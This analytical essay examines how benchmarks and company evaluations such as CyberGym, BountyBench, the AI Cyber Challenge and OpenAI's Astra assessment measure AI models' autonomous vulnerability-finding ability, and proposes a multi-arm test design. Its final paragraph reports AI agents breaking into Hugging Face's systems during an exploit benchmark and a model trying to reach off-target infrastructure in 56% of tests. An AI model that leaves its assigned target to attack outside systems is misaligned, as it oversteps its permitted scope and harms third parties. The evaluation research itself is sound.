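People's choice of targets could by itself produce the gap in Google's numbers. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of flaws in exposed infrastructure and 20% of flaws elsewhere allow remote code execution, no matter who finds them. If three-quarters of AI discoveries come from infrastructure, the share of them that allow remote code execution is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If only 15% of the other discoveries come from infrastructure, their share is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 20% = 26%.

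The CVE records give this explanation some support. Lbath and colleagues compared records that name an AI system with other records from the same issuers, the organisations that publish the entries. This removes some of the difference in targets, and the severity gap nearly disappears. Throughout 2026, the two groups had about the same share of flaws rated critical or high.

However, the two comparisons measure different things. Google used its own risk ratings and decided for itself which flaws AI had found, while Lbath and colleagues used standard severity scores and published credits. An issuer such as GitHub covers a huge range of software, so the comparison within issuers controls only loosely for what people chose to examine.

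Missing labels complicate both. If a fifth of the flaws that Google counted as "other" were AI discoveries, and half of those allowed remote code execution, then 20% of the flaws that people found without AI would allow it, not 26%, and the true gap would be wider. But companies presumably publicise serious AI discoveries more than trivial ones, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

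## How should autonomous offensive capability be measured when people choose the targets?

Unlike public records, a controlled test can separate an agent's work from a person's, because its designer decides exactly what information the agent starts with. However, in most published tests, someone has already picked the project, and often the flaw as well, before the agent starts.

### What benchmarks give away

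*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 1,507 memory errors that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 open-source projects and that developers have since fixed. The agent has to write an input that crashes the unfixed program but not the fixed one. The benchmark's four levels differ only in the information the agent is given.

| Level | What the agent receives | What it still has to work out |
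|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code from before the fix | The code region, the hypothesis and the input |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw | The exact code involved and the input |
| 2 | The same, and a record of which functions were running at the crash | The input |
| 3 | The same, and the fix itself | The input, with the cause in plain view |

Published scores are normally for level 1. Its descriptions are a median of 24 words long and usually include the type of flaw, its cause and its rough location. Wang, Shi and colleagues used a model to write them from developers' notes on each fix and dropped bugs whose notes had too little detail, so the benchmark includes only bugs that come with a good hint. The hint matters because the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code.

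*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four levels because it resembles the situation of a developer who has the code and a bug report and needs to trigger the bug. That fairly describes triage, but in a search for new bugs, nobody has the report yet.

The best model in 2025 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 17.9% of CyberGym's level 1 tasks, and GPT-5 with high reasoning solved 22.0% of a 300-task subset. Scores have risen quickly since then. The *CyberGym* web page lists Anthropic's results for later models, with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. These figures measure how often a model can reproduce a flaw from its description, a much narrower skill than finding flaws.

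Wang, Shi and colleagues ran only one agent, GPT-4.1, at every level, and its results show the gap between the two skills. It solved 9.4% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it (level 0). But the 3.5% understates what the agent could find, because the benchmark counts only the one flaw chosen for each task. An agent that finds a different, serious flaw in the same program fails.

Even when agents were told to reproduce a particular flaw, they produced 759 inputs that also crashed the fixed version. Some of these exposed incomplete fixes, and nine exposed separate flaws that nobody had reported. So the team also ran agents on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them a target bug, and manually checked every crash. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found.

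Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that reproduction scores are a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 led on both tests. This is weak evidence, since two models would rank in the same order on two unrelated tests half the time. People also partly directed the open-ended run. The 431 projects came with 1,748 programs for feeding input to particular parts of their code, and whoever wrote those programs had already decided which parts to test.

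### Paying for the right bug class

*BountyBench* tests agents on the same 40 bugs, each of which had earned a bounty, with different amounts of information about the bug. In its Detect task, an agent receives a running application, its source code and any logins it needs, and has to find a flaw and demonstrate it. For a bug that let a user delete another customer's project, the agent first gets no information about the flaw, then the bug class (a missing authorization check), then the title of the original report, which names project deletion, and finally the whole report. With the whole report, the Detect task becomes the benchmark's Exploit task.

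In 2025 an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 5% of the Detect tasks and 67.5% of the Exploit tasks, with up to three attempts at each. One running on GPT-4.1 succeeded on 0% and 55%. An evaluator would have thought these agents dangerous or nearly useless depending on whether they saw only the Exploit scores or only the Detect scores.

Across eight agents, the Detect successes were worth $9,700 in bounties. When the agents were told the bug class, the total rose to $18,705. Both totals count a bounty once for each agent that found the bug. The researchers point out that the standard catalogue has fewer than 1,000 bug classes, so an operator without the hint could get better results by using more computation to try them all.

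Trying every bug class would probably have cost more than it earned in 2025. The eight agents spent about $1,174 on the benchmark's Detect tasks without hints. If a run with a bug class costs the same, trying each of the 27 classes in the benchmark would cost about $32,000, which is more than the bounties were worth. Trying 1,000 classes would cost over $1 million. The extra runs might find flaws outside the benchmark's list, but someone would also have to sort through their false reports. The benchmark gave agents the correct class for free, so their scores with that hint partly reflect information worth thousands of dollars rather than their own ability.

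*AgentCyberRange* (2026) adds information in a different order. In its web tasks, the agent starts with only the site's address, then learns which pages are vulnerable, then the type of flaw on each. Like BountyBench, it never tests the two hints separately on the same bugs, so its results can't show which hint helps more.

### Planted bugs

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, kept people out once the search had begun. IBM reports that seven teams ran their systems autonomously for about 143 hours on 53 projects derived from critical infrastructure software. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, produced 43 working patches, and found 18 previously unknown real flaws.

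The organisers chose the projects, and the systems chose where to look within them. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, this is one of the few tests that measure recall, which was 86% for the seven systems combined. Lbath and colleagues still count planted flaws as benchmark evidence, because organisers made them for the evaluation.

Their caution seems right. If the systems had also found 86% of the real flaws, the 18 they found would mean that the 53 projects contained only about 21. That is hard to believe, because agents keep finding old flaws in heavily tested code. Planted flaws are probably easier to find, or at least more like what the people who planted them expected systems to look for. High recall on planted flaws shows that a system can search a whole project without help, but not what share of the real flaws it would find.

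### What "without human intervention" covers

These distinctions matter outside research because companies use similar tests to decide how to handle a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability levels at which the company requires safeguards. At the highest level, Critical, the company requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", where hardened means protected by extra defences. Or it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at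 this level. On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

The wording doesn't specify who may choose the targets. "Without human intervention" could mean that nobody helps after the agent starts, or that nobody has narrowed the search beforehand either. OpenAI's plain-language version, "without a person guiding each step", is looser and would cover the scan that found Copy Fail, despite the hint from Theori's researchers.

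OpenAI applied a stricter standard than its wording requires, at least in its most relevant test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff experts gave Astra a goal, each target's source code and builds, and ordinary research tools. The experts could supervise for safety and validate results, but they couldn't offer ideas or influence the research direction. OpenAI contrasts this with the usual arrangement, in which a person "points the agent at a specific attack surface the human is familiar with".

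The system card describes two targets, a web browser and an operating system kernel. In the browser, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the kernel, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

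The other evidence in OpenAI's assessment leaves the agent fewer choices, or comes from other targets.

| Test of Astra | What people supplied | What was left to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, each with a description and the fix | Turning the flaw into an attack | 100% |
| OpenAI's newer version of ExploitBench | 20 V8 flaws published after Astra's training data ends | Turning the flaw into an attack | Far more full successes than GPT-5.6 Sol, and two zero-days found along the way |
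| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it | Turning the flaw into an attack | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer tokens |
| FrontierCyber | A real product and a goal | Where to look, what to suspect and how to attack | 86 of 226 solved, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Expert-led assessment | A browser and a kernel, with source code and a goal | Where to look, what to suspect and how to attack | Working attacks on both |

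The perfect score on ExploitBench is therefore almost no evidence of an ability to work without human intervention, because every task comes with the flaw and its fix. OpenAI also thinks that knowledge of old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different published flaw in V8.

FrontierCyber is closer to the threshold. Irregular, the security company that runs it, gives the model real software or hardware with no planted flaw, and a verifiable goal. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%, doing slightly better as the rated difficulty rose. People are apparently not very good at judging which targets an agent will find difficult, which is another reason to distrust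 results from a few hand-picked targets.

Irregular also found that Astra's successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top "elite" group. This contrasts with OpenAI's success against a hardened browser and kernel, but the conditions differed. Irregular worked without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's agent could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. Seven challenges is also a small sample. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

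There is good evidence that Astra can work without help, but weaker evidence that it can do so against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI reports two successes but doesn't say how many targets it tried or how many runs each took. Treating the model as Critical was still sensible, because wrongly calling a model safe does much more harm than taking extra precautions.

Other developers set the threshold elsewhere or have none. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August risk report, offensive cyber isn't among the four threat models in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no threshold there, although it drove more of the report's changes than anything else. Lbath and colleagues say that companies assess their cyber thresholds mostly through internal evaluations, which makes results hard to compare.

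### One score for two abilities

To judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator can measure the bugs it finds by itself (its unaided yield) and how many more an expert finds with the model than without it (the expert uplift). These need separate tests, because a test either includes an expert's choices or leaves them out.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose that an agent searching alone has a 5% chance of reaching the flawed part of a program, and a 60% chance of recognising and proving the flaw once it gets there. An expert who has never seen the flaw has a 30% chance of picking the right part, and a 6% chance of finding the flaw without the agent.

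| Test | Calculation | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that gives the location | 60% | 60% |
| Agent alone | 5% × 60% | 3% |
| Expert chooses the region, agent searches | 30% × 60% | 18% |
| Expert alone | Assumed | 6% |

The benchmark result is 20 times the agent's unaided rate of 3%, so it overstates what the agent can do alone. The unaided test understates how much the model can help an expert. The model's unaided rate is half the expert's, so an evaluator might conclude that it adds little, but it triples what the expert can do.

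The benchmark also overstates what an expert and an agent can do together, because its designers know where the flaw is and a working expert doesn't. Heelan also knew where the flaw was in his narrow experiment. An evaluator can't measure expert uplift by running CyberGym at level 1 or 2, because a working expert has to choose where to look and will sometimes be wrong.

The right measure depends on the threat. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says its models could cause serious harm if malicious people use them or if the models take unauthorised actions themselves. Unaided yield is the right measure for a model acting against its instructions, and probably for attackers with little skill. Expert uplift is the right measure for a well-trained criminal or state group, which can make the choices that the agent makes badly. The Critical conditions, and the expert-led test that OpenAI built around them,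 cover only unaided work. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, and expert direction is one thing that could raise the result.

Neither quantity can be interpreted without a cost. An agent that succeeds 3% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 independent attempts, which might cost less than an hour of an expert's time. But attempts by copies of the same model aren't fully independent, and somebody has to check what they report, so the only way to find the true cost is to run the search.

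### A test with several arms

A fairer design would run one agent on one set of programs and change only who chooses where to look. Momeu and Sen did something similar when they changed one guidance file between audits, but none of their conditions specified a part of the code to examine.

A script first divides each program into regions of similar size, perhaps 5,000 lines. The agent has the same harness, tools and token budget in every arm of the test, and the budget includes any tokens it spends on ranking. The arms are:

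- **project only**, in which the agent gets the program and a general request
- **random region**, in which it starts from regions that the script draws at random
- **model-ranked region**, in which the model first ranks the regions and the agent starts from the top
- **expert-chosen region**, in which a person picks the regions before seeing any results
- **region plus hypothesis**, in which the person also writes down what might be wrong there
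- **expert without the agent**, in which a person of similar experience searches the same programs with ordinary tools

The agent can read any code in every arm, so a region is only a starting point. Random regions are needed as a comparison because any starting point, even a useless one, spreads the runs out. If the model's ranking does no better than the random draw, its judgement about where to look adds nothing, however many bugs it finds.

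Reviewers who don't know which arm produced a report check whether the flaw is real and new, and they merge duplicates. The experts log their hours separately for choosing targets and checking reports, since even the fully autonomous arms need someone to check. The test then scores each arm by both confirmed new bugs per dollar of tokens and confirmed new bugs per hour of expert time.

The results for ten programs might look like this, with $5,000 of tokens in each arm that uses the agent. All the numbers are invented.

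| Arm | Hours choosing or searching | Hours checking | Confirmed new bugs | Bugs per $1,000 of tokens | Bugs per expert hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project only | 0 | 40 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Random region | 0 | 30 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Model-ranked region | 0 | 36 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.39 |
| Expert-chosen region | 30 | 30 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| Region plus hypothesis | 50 | 20 | 18 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
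| Expert without the agent | 200 | 0 | 8 | – | 0.04 |

Without human help, the agent finds 10 bugs if it starts searching immediately and 14 if it ranks the regions first. Evaluators should decide which figure to headline before the test, or they will be tempted to report the better one.

Estimating expert uplift requires comparing equal amounts of expert time with and without the agent. The expert who chose regions spent 60 hours and got 20 bugs. At the rate of 0.04 bugs an hour without the agent, the same time would have produced 2.4, so the agent added about 17.6. Compared with the model-ranked arm, the expert added six bugs to the agent's results for 24 more hours. A company that published only one of these figures could make the same model look nearly independent of experts or a great help to them.

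The best arm also depends on whether tokens or expert time is scarcer. Expert choice finds more bugs per dollar of tokens, while the model's ranking finds more per expert hour. If an expert hour costs $250, both arms cost $1,000 per bug. Expert choice is cheaper at lower hourly rates, and the model's ranking is cheaper at higher ones. In this example, the expert's hypotheses reduced the total number of bugs found by drawing the agent away from other bugs, as Momeu and Sen's restrictive instructions did in practice.

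### Objections to the test

**Testing on old bugs is a problem because a model's training data may describe them.** Wang, Shi and colleagues compared success rates on bugs from before and after each model's training cutoff and found no statistically significant difference. But the samples of newer bugs were so small that even GPT-4.1's drop of about two-fifths, from 9.7% to 5.6%, wasn't significant. The test proposed here avoids most of this problem by counting only flaws that nobody has reported. It would have to keep agents off the web, where some of them would look up public bug lists. It should also run all the arms at the same time on the same version of each program, so that a fix prompted by one arm can't help another and maintainers don't have to wait for their reports.

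An expert can be contaminated too, since someone who has worked on a program may choose a region because they already suspect a bug there. Such knowledge is a legitimate part of expertise, but testers should log it and use several experts so that the result doesn't depend on one person's history.

**It would cost too much.** The example above is too small to support a firm conclusion. If bug counts vary like other random counts, the difference between 20 and 14 is about what chance alone would produce. Detecting a real difference of that size with 80% probability would take about 75 programs. More runs on the same ten programs would not be a substitute, because they would keep finding the same bugs.

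At $150 an hour, the full test on 75 programs would cost nearly $700,000. A version with only the model-ranked and expert-chosen arms would cost about $180,000. Evaluators could also reduce the full test's cost by using fewer programs for the expert working without the agent, who accounts for about a third of it. These are large sums for an academic group; Wang, Shi and colleagues spent over $40,000 on API credits for their study. The cost seems reasonable for a company deciding whether its model needs the strictest safeguards, although an outside evaluator should run the test.

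Nobody knows how many flaws the ten programs contain, so nobody can say what share of them any arm found. The arms can still be compared, because the unknown total cancels out. If the programs contain 100 flaws, the expert-chosen arm found 20% of them and the model-ranked arm found 14%. If they contain 1,000, the shares are 2% and 1.4%. In both cases, the expert-chosen arm found about 1.4 times as many.

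Comparisons over time are harder because developers fix the flaws each test finds, leaving fewer for a later model to find. Testing on old versions of the programs doesn't help, because their flaws will be public by then. Evaluators can solve this by running the older and newer agents on the same current software, for as long as the older agent's developer keeps it available.

**People still choose the programs** in every arm described so far, so the test can't show whether an agent would pick good targets for itself. xclow3n's results suggest that this choice can matter more than anything that happens afterwards. The evaluators could at least draw the programs at random from a published list, so that nobody favours those that suit the agent. To test the agent's own choice, they could add an arm in which it gets the whole list and a single budget and decides which programs to search, then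 compare its yield with the yield on the randomly drawn programs.

That arm needs offline copies of everything on the list. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym, where people had assigned every target. OpenAI later rebuilt the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting infrastructure nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach that infrastructure in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. These tests measure whether a model will leave its assigned target, not how well it would choose a new one. The updated ExploitGym keeps its environment offline throughout each run.
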